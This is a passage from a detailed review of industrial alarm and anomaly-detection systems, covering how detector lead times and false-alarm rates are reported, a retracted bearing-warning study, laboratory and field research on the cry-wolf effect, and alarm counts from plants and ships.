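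Vautier and colleagues conclude that the system significantly reduced alert fatigue, but they give no alert counts from before or after and no measure of how people responded. The report lists only the top cases, so it would be short even with a poor detector, and the feedback is better evidence for ranking and cutting the list than for the detector. The readers were also specialists reviewing a daily email, who have more time than a console operator. Most of the remaining false positives came from conditions unlike the training data.

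### Predicting alarms and failures

Strem and colleagues report F1 scores for their five-minute alarm predictions at two waste incineration plants but not false alarms per day, which can be roughly estimated from their sample sizes. The second plant had 16,767 first alarms in six months, or about 92 a day. If the model's errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, its F1 of 86 on balanced test data would mean a sensitivity of 86% and a false-alarm probability of 14%. Run once a minute, it would falsely flag about 190 minutes a day and catch 79 alarms, a precision of roughly 30%. The same estimate for the first plant, where the F1 was about 69, gives about 440 false flags and 20 true ones a day, a precision of 4%.

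Even the F1 scores may be too high, because Strem and colleagues split the samples at random into training and test sets. The second plant had about 184 samples a day, each covering 15 minutes. That totals 2,760 minutes, but a day has only 1,440, so the samples overlapped and many test samples must share readings with training samples. Training on the first five months and testing on the sixth would have avoided this.

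Villalobos and colleagues also left out false alarms for their extruder forecasts, whereas the coal-mill study counted its false warnings.

Research on computer hardware has gone further in reporting lead time and false alarms together. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes Falcon, a system that predicts failures of graphics processors in large computing clusters. For the failures Falcon detected, the median lead time was between 17 and 36 hours across four types of fault. On one type of fault, a rival model caught every failure but also raised 121 false positives. Its precision was 4.7%, which implies about six real failures among 127 warnings.

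Falcon warns only when several recent scores exceed the threshold. For one type of fault, removing this rule raised sensitivity from 42% to 69%, but the published F1 scores imply that precision fell from about 61% to 29%.

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) compared detectors' lead times at an alert rate fixed in advance. Most detectors had a median lead of zero, meaning that at least half of the events had begun by the time of the first alert. The best detector had an average lead of seven time steps but a median of 1.5, because a few long leads raised the average.

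### The bearing warnings at 20% of life

The clearest case of a misleading lead time comes from *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026), in which Sánchez Andreu withdrew the main claims of their own paper, first released in January. The January paper applied a frozen encoder, a neural network trained on one kind of data and then used unchanged to extract features from another, to bearing vibration. The encoder had supposedly learned from brief disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors. The anomaly score measured how far a bearing's features had moved from those of its early life.

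One test used 17 bearings that an earlier experiment had run until they failed. The original method ignored the first 5% of each bearing's life and used the next 15% as the healthy baseline, so it could not warn before 20%. The median warning came at 20.13% of life. Fifteen of the 17 warnings came within a minute of the end of the baseline, and all came within five minutes.

The paper reported a median lead time of 190 minutes. A warning at 20% of life always has a lead of 80% of life, which is 190 minutes for a bearing that lasts just under four hours and 380 minutes for one that lasts twice as long. Ranking the bearings by lead time gave the same order as ranking them by total life. The lead time therefore depended on how long each bearing lasted and is little evidence of when the method could detect wear. A plant also could not use the method, because nobody knows when a bearing has reached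 20% of its life until it has failed.

Sánchez Andreu then repeated the test with a baseline of fixed length in minutes. A warning counted as a success only if the method raised no false alarm early on and later gave a lasting detection. Features were still available for nine of the bearings, and the test compared the method with a simple score built from ten standard vibration measures, such as overall strength and peak height.

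| Method | Successes | Early false alarms | Median lead among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 6 of 9 | none | 1.5 minutes |
| Ten vibration measures | 9 of 9 | none | 74 minutes |

The encoder method did much worse when its healthy reference came from other recordings. It then flagged 69% of early readings on average, and only one bearing met the test for success. The 74-minute figure is also uncertain, because nobody recorded when each fault physically began.

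The audit found a separate error in the results for a second set of bearings. The saved features were about a trillionth of the expected size, which is typical of a network with random starting weights. The program probably read the wrong level of the file of trained weights and continued despite the mismatch. Training on gravitational-wave data therefore can't explain the results.

The comparison also did not use equal false-alarm rates, although the original paper had presented it that way. Each threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of healthy data. On healthy data not used to set the threshold, the supposed gravitational-wave encoder flagged between 0.05% and 16.6% over three runs, and a rival encoder flagged between 2.1% and 4.6%. One headline figure was that the method flagged readings late in a bearing's life 859.5 times as often as healthy ones. That figure was 3,438 flags divided by four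 false flags, so four more false flags would have halved it.

Part of the result held up when the false-alarm rates were matched afterwards at about 0.09%. The apparently untrained network flagged 49% of late-life readings in one run, against 37% for the ten vibration measures, and it also flagged more in the other two. Sánchez Andreu treats this as a lead for a new study because it rests on only three runs.

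### Scoring rules that flatter a detector

The bearing baseline is an unusual error, but several common scoring practices also make detectors look better than they are.

Under point adjustment, if a detector flags any moment of an event, every moment of that event counts as detected. Suppose a 10,000-minute recording includes one 600-minute attack, the length of the longest attack on SWaT. A detector that flags one minute in 100 at random will flag about six minutes of the attack and 94 normal minutes, for an F1 of 0.02. Point adjustment counts all 600 attack minutes as detected, which raises F1 to 0.93. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* cites several studies that found that point adjustment favors random predictions.

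Another practice is to choose the threshold using the test data's labels. Shi and colleagues did this on HAI, and their score caught 67% of attack readings at exactly 1% false alarms. A plant has no such labels and must set its threshold beforehand. When Shi and colleagues set theirs beforehand, aiming for 0.5% false alarms, the score caught 72% of attack readings but gave 2.19% false alarms. The detector's original scoring rule stayed close to that target, at 0.51%, but caught only 38%. Blakely also set the 0.1% thresholds from the test results, which makes the comparison between detectors fair, but a plant could not count on getting that false alarm rate. Parvez's alarm-flood predictions have the same weakness.

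Adding faults to healthy data solves the shortage of events and gives exact labels, but the other measurements do not respond to the fault as they would in a real plant, where a low flow meter reading makes the controller open a valve. Blakely tried to allow for this by moving related measurements together in some disturbances. The results also depend on which faults the researcher invents. One of Blakely's detectors uses only the rate at which readings change, so it could not detect a constant offset on the sodium facility, but it detected four other disturbances almost perfectly.

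Detectors that flag the same number of moments can create different workloads. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, two detectors had the same alert rate, but one produced 17 separate runs of alerts and the other produced 10. Someone who must look into each run has 70% more runs to check with the first detector.

A detector that warns constantly always warns early, so lead times are easy to inflate unless the test also counts false alarms. Results also depend on which warnings count as correct. *M²AD* (2025) scored a detector on industrial equipment at Amazon under two rules. The strict rule required a warning at least a day before the maintenance work order, and the lenient rule accepted any warning within a seven-day window. The detector did better under the lenient rule, but that score is weaker evidence that a maintenance team would have had time to act.

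### LARM and ALARM

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* sets out nine properties that a good metric should have. For example, a metric should score a detector higher if it finds one more event, gives fewer false alarms, gives one alarm per event instead of several, or warns earlier in the event. None of 37 existing metrics has all nine properties, and F1 has three. The paper proposes two metrics that meet its requirements, LARM and a more forgiving version called ALARM.

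For a recording with N events, LARM is

LARM = (1/N) × Σ (1 + α)/2ᵏ − 2F − Σ β.

The first sum covers the detected events. For each one, k is the number of separate alarms during the event, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that grows as the detector flags more of the event, especially its beginning. F is the number of false alarms. The second sum covers the periods between events, where β runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the number of falsely flagged moments. Detecting events adds at most 1 to the score, and each false alarm subtracts at least 2. A detector that raises a single false alarm therefore scores below 0, the score of a detector that never raises an alarm.

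ALARM rewards each detected event with a full point:

ALARM = D + Q − β − (F + 1.5E + 0.5L)/t.

D is the number of detected events, and Q is the average of (1 + α)/2ᵏ over them. F now counts only false alarms that touch no event. E counts alarms that start before an event and run into it, and L counts alarms that continue after an event ends. The tolerance t, two by default, is the number of false alarms that one detected event offsets.

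Suppose a plant has one 600-minute event and three 20-minute events. Detector A flags all of the long event, misses the short ones, and raises 12 one-minute false alarms in a quiet period. Detector B flags the first five minutes of every event and raises a single one-minute false alarm in the same quiet period.

| | F1 | LARM | ALARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.94 | −24.7 | −4.9 |
| Detector B | 0.06 | −1.0 | 4.5 |
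| No warnings at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 ranks A higher because 600 of the 660 event minutes belong to the long event, while ALARM ranks B higher because it counts events and interruptions. An operator would also prefer B, which gives four true alarms and one false one, while A gives one true and 12 false. LARM ranks both below a detector that never warns, which is too strict for a plant where missing an event costs much more than a false alarm. A plant can adjust for this with the tolerance in ALARM, but has to set it based on its own costs.

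Neither metric suits forecast-based warnings as it stands. Both treat the labelled start of an event as exact, so a warning that ends an hour before the event counts as a false alarm. To use ALARM for forecasts, a plant would have to label the period when a warning would be useful and score warnings against that period.

### Vendors' claims

Vendors often publish even less than researchers do. In September 2026 the Texas company ControlRooms launched a system of AI agents for chemical and energy plants, according to its press release in Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. The company claims that the system finds anomalies before conventional alarms sound and filters out false positives, that more than 30 plants use it, and that it delivers value within 28 days.

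The press release gives no false-alarm rate, lead time, number of missed upsets or test data. Its largest specific benefit, $25 million in extra annual earnings or cumulative gain (the wording is unclear), is one customer's projection for 2030. The number of plants shows that customers are willing to try the product, but a count of upsets caught and missed would be stronger evidence. A buyer could ask for a log of every alert and every upset, with or without an alert, over several months at one plant.

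### No direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared forecast-based warnings with anomaly scores on the same industrial events at equal false-alarm rates. Blakely comes closest, testing 11 detectors on the same disturbances at the same false-alarm probability. One detector is a forecasting network, but its residuals serve only as an anomaly score. The disturbances are artificial, and Blakely reports no lead times.

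Wen and Chen's engine test measures whether a score rises before failure, but it includes no model trained to predict the failure directly. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* compares detectors at the same alert rate and reports their lead times, but all the detectors are anomaly scores.

A fair comparison would set both methods to the same number of false alarm episodes a month on earlier healthy data, then report how many real failures each warned of and how far ahead. It would also include an ordinary limit alarm, since an early warning is useful only for the extra minutes it gives over the alarm the operator already has. Until someone runs such a test, claims that either method warns earlier than the other rest on comparisons between different plants, faults and numbers of false alarms.

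## Do false alarms make people trust and answer a warning system less?

A false alarm may change how the operator responds to the next alarm, an effect that the cost rule for acting on a warning leaves out. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) traces the name to a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In laboratory experiments, people answer fewer alarms when most are false. The effect is much smaller when they can check an alarm and have time to do so, and it did not appear in a field study of air traffic controllers.

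### Trust and behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Answering an alarm is a behaviour, and it does not always follow from trust. An operator who distrusts an alarm may still answer it because the procedure says so, and one who trusts it may miss it while busy. According to Lee and See, trust guides behaviour most when a system is too complex to understand fully. That describes an anomaly score from a neural network better than it describes a limit on a tank level.

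Wiczorek and Manzey measured both trust and responses to alarms in their simulated plant, where students could not check whether an alarm was true. Before the main task, each student estimated how often the alarms were right and marked their trust on a 20-centimetre line. The share of alarms that students answered correlated more strongly with this estimate (0.65) than with their trust (0.35). Trust did not explain the link between the estimate and the response.

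Students trusted the alarms least when half of them were true. Those whose alarms were true only 10% of the time trusted them more, but answered the fewest. The students may have been rating how predictable the alarms were, since an alarm that is nearly always false is easy to predict. A plant that surveys its operators' trust may therefore learn little about whether they will respond to alarms.

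### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system warns, from reliance, which is not checking when it is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any dependence on automation.) In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler state that Meyer's analysis implies a rational operator's compliance should depend only on the share of warnings that are correct (precision), and reliance only on the share of silences that are correct.

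False alarms mainly make operators less likely to respond when an alarm sounds, while misses mainly make them less likely to rely on the system when it is silent. If a detector gives many false alarms but never misses an event, a rational operator may hesitate when it sounds but has no reason to check the plant while the detector is quiet.

Both numbers also change with the base rate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, gave all participants the detector that Wiczorek and Manzey simulated and varied only how many of the inspected products were faulty.

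| Faulty products | Precision | Silences that are correct | All decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 61% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | 64% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% | 76% |

### Probability matching

The best-known experiment on the cry-wolf effect is reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). In it, 138 students did a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same students, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the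 main task also changed response rates modestly.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms gives worse results than a fixed rule. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones. Someone who answers 75% of them is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, while someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. If only 25% are true, matching is again right 62.5% of the time, and ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time. In this second case, matching also misses three quarters of the real events.

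People may also keep answering alarms but do so more slowly. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and clearly more slowly when 25% were.

### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 students in a simulated chemical plant control room. The 56 students in the first experiment are apparently the same people whose trust Wiczorek and Manzey measured, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

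Each student ordered chemicals, subtracting the amount in stock from the amount needed, while also inspecting containers of finished product as they passed. A detector showed a red light for a suspected fault and a green light otherwise, and the student had five seconds to click "rework" or let the container go. A right decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5. Students first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the detector's actual error counts, so they knew how often it was wrong.

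By the second block of 100 containers, students answered about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. The averages at lower precision looked like probability matching, but individual students responded very differently from one another. Of the 35 students who worked at a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The 16 with mixed responses tended to answer more alarms than matching would predict, for example 66% when half were true.

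Ignoring alarms was a good strategy in this game. At 10% precision, a student who ignored every alarm was right for 90% of them and had more time for orders. The three groups with the lowest precision sent more orders than the other two.

### Alarms that people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could check a container by opening an image that always showed whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders. This time, nobody at low precision ignored 90% of the alarms, and at 10% and 30% precision only two students ignored more than half. Checking was the most common response at every precision up to 70%.

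As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less precise. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at 10% precision, but to only 82% at 70% precision, where many of them acted without checking. Checking took time, though, and students in the three groups with the lowest precision sent about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 when they could not check.

At 10% precision, checking alarms probably lost participants points overall. Checking an alarm earned two points on average, only 0.4 more than ignoring it, while participants could earn about 1.1 points in eight seconds at the ordering pace of the first experiment. At 50% precision, checking earned two points more on average than ignoring, so it was clearly worth the time.

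Manzey and colleagues point out that students at 90% precision accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, while students at 10% precision would not accept the same risk of passing a faulty one. Both errors carried the same penalty, but the students may have felt that a miss was worse in a chemical plant. They may also have felt safer following a warning than overriding it.

The other two experiments, each with 60 students, made checking harder in different ways. In the third, a check involved two measurements and took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth, students also had to open and close valves in a set order to change the plant's coolant.

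| Experiment | Students | Time for a check | Other work | Most common response at 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | no check possible | orders | ignore |
| Second | 80 | 8 seconds | orders | check |
| Third | 60 | 14 seconds | orders | check |
| Fourth | 60 | as in the second | orders and coolant | ignore |

The extra job brought the cry-wolf effect back at 10% precision, where three of the 12 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. At 70% precision, it also led students to act on most alarms without checking, while at 30% and 50% they still mostly checked. With only 12 students at each level, the size of these differences is uncertain. However, Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bliss and Dunn that also found a stronger cry-wolf effect when people had more work.

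Reviews of other experiments also suggest that being able to check alarms affects how people respond to them. In seven of his own studies, Bliss found that at most 12% of participants answered nearly all alarms or nearly none when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

Schuler combined results from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. As precision rose, people more often acted on warnings without checking them, and they checked more often as it fell. Misses seemed to increase checking more than false alarms did, although that difference could be due to chance.

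### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Meyer's analysis implies that false alarms should not affect what people do while a system is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials.

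The false alarms hurt performance more than the misses did. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with the miss-prone aid. The false-alarm group also detected failures less well than students with no aid. Their steering was worse even while the aid was silent, with an average error of 243, compared with 98 to 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. The miss-prone group's average error was 182, but the difference in steering error between the two faulty-aid groups could be due to chance.

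Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. Another explanation is that students may have read the gauge in advance because they expected to need it on nearly every trial. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility, but they note that reading the gauge in advance should have made students answer faster, and these students answered more slowly. They also suggest that false alarms interrupt people more often and are easier to notice than misses. The alarms also gave students little information, because only 56% were true and half of all trials had a failure anyway.

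Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used less extreme error rates. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green signal suggesting the answer. After every image, students learned whether they had been right, which made misses as visible as false alarms. Misses did not affect compliance, as students responded to red signals the same way whether 75% or 95% of green signals were correct. But false alarms again reduced reliance. When only 75% of the red signals were correct, students gave no weight to the green ones, although 90% of these were correct.

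Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover in their four experiments. Students' response to a green light depended on how often green lights were correct, regardless of the precision of the red lights. But the experiments were not designed to test this, because the precision of red lights and the accuracy of green lights always changed together.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found an advantage for a system with more false alarms. They asked student pilots to steer a cursor while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alerting system made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters for 12 pilots, and four misses and 16 false alarms for another 12.

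The second group steered more accurately and was much better at telling dangerous encounters from safe ones, scoring 3.4 compared with 1.9 on a standard scale where zero means guessing. The cry-wolf effect appeared only as a delay of about a second in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement in detection. Part of it may come from the delay itself, because a conflict is easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. The second system was also slightly more accurate than the first.

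The false-alarm-prone aids in these two experiments had very different false alarm rates. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the aid sounded on 80% of trials without a failure. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment with pilots, the system sounded on just under half of the safe encounters, and about 70% of its alerts were true. A low threshold may therefore help as long as alerts remain informative. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which far fewer than half of the alerts are true.

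### The 70% cut-off

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis looked for the reliability below which an automated aid is worse than none. According to Schuler, it used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an aid, and the benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 0.70. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, so the cut-off is an average with much scatter around it. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same synthesis, put the cut-off at about 0.75.

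Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable helped people detect signals, which is consistent with a cut-off in this region. People still performed well below the best level possible with those aids.

Reliability here means the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions not to raise an alarm, so it differs from precision. In the table of detectors above, reliability (the last column) rises only from 61% to 76%, while precision rises from 10% to 90%. The minute-by-minute detector in the earlier example is right on 99.9% of minutes, far above the cut-off, but only 0.7% of its alarms are true.

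The cut-off is therefore of little use for judging an industrial detector. It comes from experiments where events were common, often occurring on about half of all trials. An operator cannot work out from a vendor's statement that a detector is "95% reliable" what share of its alarms will be true.

### Air traffic controllers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in working air traffic controllers. They analysed aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts warning that aircraft were coming too close together. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

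Air traffic control centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at these centres responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the high rate of false alerts did not seem to cause a cry-wolf effect and that the alerting software needed no major change.

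Leaving a false alert unanswered is the right decision, so a count of unanswered alerts alone cannot show a cry-wolf effect. The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could judge each alert against what they saw. Their situation resembles the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues more than the first. This comparison is supported by the finding that controllers complied less with alerts and relied more on the absence of an alert when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise.

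Centres in the study with many false alerts may also differ in traffic, staffing or training, and any of these could hide an effect of false alerts. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true, spread over several centres, so the study could have missed a small drop in the response to true alerts. The result shows that professionals can work without obvious harm when almost half the alerts are false, but not what they would do if 99% were false.

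### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

An operator who cannot check an alarm has to decide whether to act on it from its precision and the cost of each kind of mistake. In the game that Manzey and colleagues designed, a miss cost as much as a needless rework, so ignoring an alarm was the better choice whenever precision was below 50%. On the wind farm in the earlier example, an inspection was worth its cost when the alarm had more than about a 6% chance of being true. An alarm that is true one time in ten would therefore justify an inspection on the wind farm but not a rework in the game.

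Manzey and colleagues also call ignoring low-precision alarms rational for maximising correct decisions, but not safe. The person who ignores an alarm saves their own time immediately, but ignoring a rare true alarm may harm the whole plant. Probability matching is hard to defend whether the goal is correct decisions or safety, because it means choosing at random which alarms to answer.

Where misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already have to respond to every warning of an imminent collision. Such a rule works if alarms are rare enough for people to answer them all, which they could not do at 25 alarms a minute.

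When precision is above 50% and nobody can check the alarms, they advise automating the response, since people would follow nearly every alarm anyway. That advice is less convincing for a plant. Reworking a container took one click, while responding to a process alarm may mean shutting down a unit, so it may still be worth consulting a person who can weigh other information.

If ignoring an alarm is the best response, it does not meet the standards' definition of an alarm, and the plant should remove it or change its threshold. If each operator decides instead, the night crew may ignore an alarm that the day crew always answers.

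### Repeated errors by AI advisers

Newer research looks at AI systems whose advice users can accept or reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies, most published between 2023 and 2025. The studies measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A person who accepts everything from an adviser that is right 90% of the time will do well on average without showing any ability to spot the other 10%.

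Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people can make this distinction, which agrees with what Wiczorek and Manzey found for alarms. Common ways of helping users, such as explaining the advice, improved results in seven studies, worsened them in five and had no clear effect in six. A control-room supplier therefore cannot assume that adding explanations to its warnings will make operators better at rejecting false ones.

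Schuler describes two studies of how people react when an aid's error rate changes. In 2022, Hutchinson and colleagues had participants classify underwater vessels with an automated aid. The aid's reliability stayed at 75% for some participants and moved between 55% and 95% for others. People slowly used the aid more when it improved, and their use fell by a larger amount when it got worse. In a 2023 follow-up with aids that were 60% or 90% reliable, participants used the aid too little at first and adjusted slowly.

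If plant operators behave the same way, their response to a bad detector will not recover as soon as it is repaired. A plant that cuts a detector's false alarms by 90% might see little change in how operators respond in the first weeks, and could wrongly conclude that the repair had failed. Telling operators what has changed and showing them the new record of true and false alarms might speed up the recovery, but none of these experiments tested that in a plant.

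### From students to plant operators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or other novices. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise. Trained operators know the process, have written procedures, and face real consequences if they ignore a true alarm. These differences could make the cry-wolf effect weaker in operators than it was in the laboratory.

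Manzey and colleagues list several features of their experiments that may have distorted the results. The students dealt with one type of alarm, whereas a control room may have thousands, some of them connected. Clicking a button took almost no effort, which may have made students more willing to act when precision was high. A miss had no worse consequences than a false alarm, which may have made them more willing to ignore alarms when precision was low. In a plant, a check also rarely removes all doubt.

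Other differences could make the effect stronger in a plant. The sessions lasted minutes or hours, while operators may hear the same false alarm for years. The lowest precision in these experiments was 10%, and even that required a fault in one container out of 20. With the minute-by-minute detector, an operator would hear about 146 false alarms for every true one. No result described here shows how people respond to so many false alarms, and extending the trend below 10% would be a guess. Records from real control rooms are better evidence.

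Laboratory results may also apply better to some kinds of warning than to others. An operator who gets a high-level alarm can often check a second level gauge or the flows in and out of the tank, as students could check in some of the experiments. An anomaly score that combines 42 inputs has no single gauge to compare it with, and an operator cannot confirm a forecast of trouble in 40 minutes until some of that time has passed. The experiment without a check may be the closer match for these warnings, unless the system also shows which measurements caused the warning and the operator has time to look at them.

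## What evidence is there of alarm fatigue in industrial control rooms?

Operators in plants and on ships receive far more alarms than the guidelines recommend, and they report that most of these alarms need no action. These conditions could well cause alarm fatigue. To show that they do, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months and find that their responses to true alarms get worse as needless alarms accumulate. No published study of an industrial control room appears to have done this.

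Researchers have looked for alarm fatigue in industrial control rooms by counting alarms, questioning operators, timing responses in simulators and investigating accidents. In health care, a recent scoping review found 32 studies of alarm fatigue, but they defined the term in varying ways, which makes their results hard to combine.

### Alarm counts in plants

Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed chemical and power plants for HSE and presented the results in *Alarming performance* (1998). Operators in the survey received about five alarms every ten minutes, according to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* in Chemical Processing. Their report for HSE concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable, according to Human Factors 101.

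The Abnormal Situation Management consortium, an industry research group, collected alarm rates from 37 consoles during normal operation. The median was 1.77 alarms per ten minutes, and a few very noisy consoles pulled the average up to 2.3. At least half of the consoles were below two, the threshold for a poor rate in the guidelines, but at least half were also well above the target of one. The two surveys covered different plants, so the lower figure is not evidence that alarm systems improved.

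Counts also depend on what the plant calls an alarm. According to Honeywell's *Synopsis*, a digest of an engineering colloquium, the system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England produced 730 alarms a day labelled "alert" and 5,970 labelled "information" in 1997. Counting only the "alert" alarms gives five per ten minutes, while counting both categories gives 47. Under ISA's definition, a message that only informs is not an alarm, but it can still interrupt the operator.

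High alarm rates still occur. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, recently audited the cabins from which drillers control offshore wells. Its *Report on alarm management systems in drillers cabins* describes high alarm rates and many standing alarms at several companies. Several companies had also not properly analysed the driller's workload, so they could not know how many alarms the driller had time for.

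### Forty million events on 11 ships

The largest recent set of alarm data comes from ships. A modern engine control room is like a small plant control room, with a console, an automation system and thousands of measurements. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. Lloyd's Register inspects and certifies ships, and it also sells advice on alarm management. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, a conference paper by Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), analyses the same data.

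The data cover about 40 million events over about 2,000 days of operation. (The conference paper gives 2,000 hours, but its records for one ship alone cover a year.) That is about 20,000 events per ship per day, far more than the number of alarms that sounded, so most of the events must be other log entries, such as an alarm clearing or a crew member acknowledging it. The daily alarm rates are therefore more informative than the event total.

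| Where | Alarms a day | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline target | 144 | 1 |
| 37 plant consoles, median | 255 | 1.8 |
| 37 plant consoles, average | 331 | 2.3 |
| HSE survey of plants | 720 | 5 |
| Two cruise ships, average | about 1,850 | 13 |
| Noisiest cruise ship, average | about 2,600 | 18 |

The average alarm rate on these cruise ships is above the threshold for an alarm flood. Ferries had much lower rates, and two met the recommended average. Fewer than half of the 11 ships stayed under 30 alarms an hour, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026), a news article on the study. A rate of 30 an hour is five times the guideline target.

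The ships all exceeded ten alarms in ten minutes at their peak. The highest ten-minute count was 21 on a product tanker and 4,691, or nearly eight a second, on a cruise ship. Nobody can read eight alarms a second, so such a peak is clear evidence of overload.

The ten most frequent alarms on each ship made up between 12% and 90% of that ship's alarms. The average was 39%, and the guideline maximum is 5%. On one cruise ship, the spa pool's treatment plant raised about 97,000 alarms in a year. An engineer there said operators sometimes took turns sitting and muting the spa alarms.

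Five of the ships were certified to run with nobody in the engine control room for part of the time, so that engineers could sleep. On average, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of the periods between 10 pm and 6 am, with a range across the five ships of 30% to 94%. Broken sleep can also make people respond badly to alarms, and a study that measured only response times could confuse this tiredness with distrust.

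Schliemann-Haug and colleagues chose ships with good safety records because they reasoned that problems found on the best ships probably also exist on others. Their sample included no container ships or bulk carriers, so it does not represent the world's fleet.

### What the crews did with the alarms

Alarm counts measure operators' exposure to alarms, not the change in response that constitutes fatigue. The ship study also recorded that many crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them. On these systems, a silenced but unacknowledged alarm does not sound again when the measurement crosses its limit a second time. Silencing therefore stops a chattering alarm, but a later, more serious crossing would also be silent.

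*How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (Lloyd's Register, 2025) describes researchers watching one cruise ship leave port. They saw 42 alarms, of which the watchkeeper silenced 34 as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in the same period. The researchers missed the other 64 because several sounded at once or the watchkeeper had silenced them earlier.

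Crews also underestimated how many alarms they received. Engineers on one large cruise ship estimated 22 an hour, when the average was 105. On a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, bridge officers received 163 alarms in 2 hours 41 minutes and guessed 50 to 70. Most of the alarms came from the radar and the electronic chart, and the officers navigated mainly by looking out of the windows.

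Of the industrial evidence, this comes closest to showing alarm fatigue. Crew members who had heard thousands of needless alarms silenced most of the new ones and could not recall most of them. But silencing an irrelevant alarm is a correct response, just as the air traffic controllers were right to leave false alerts unanswered. To show fatigue, the researchers would also have needed to record how the crews responded to true alarms, and to compare noisy ships with quiet ones or new crew members with experienced ones.

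### What operators say

*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms. In the HSE survey, 96 control-room operators at 15 sites recalled their ten most typical alarms and said that 26% of these required action. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues gave an adapted version of its questionnaire to 65 officers on 15 ships, who said that 29% required action.

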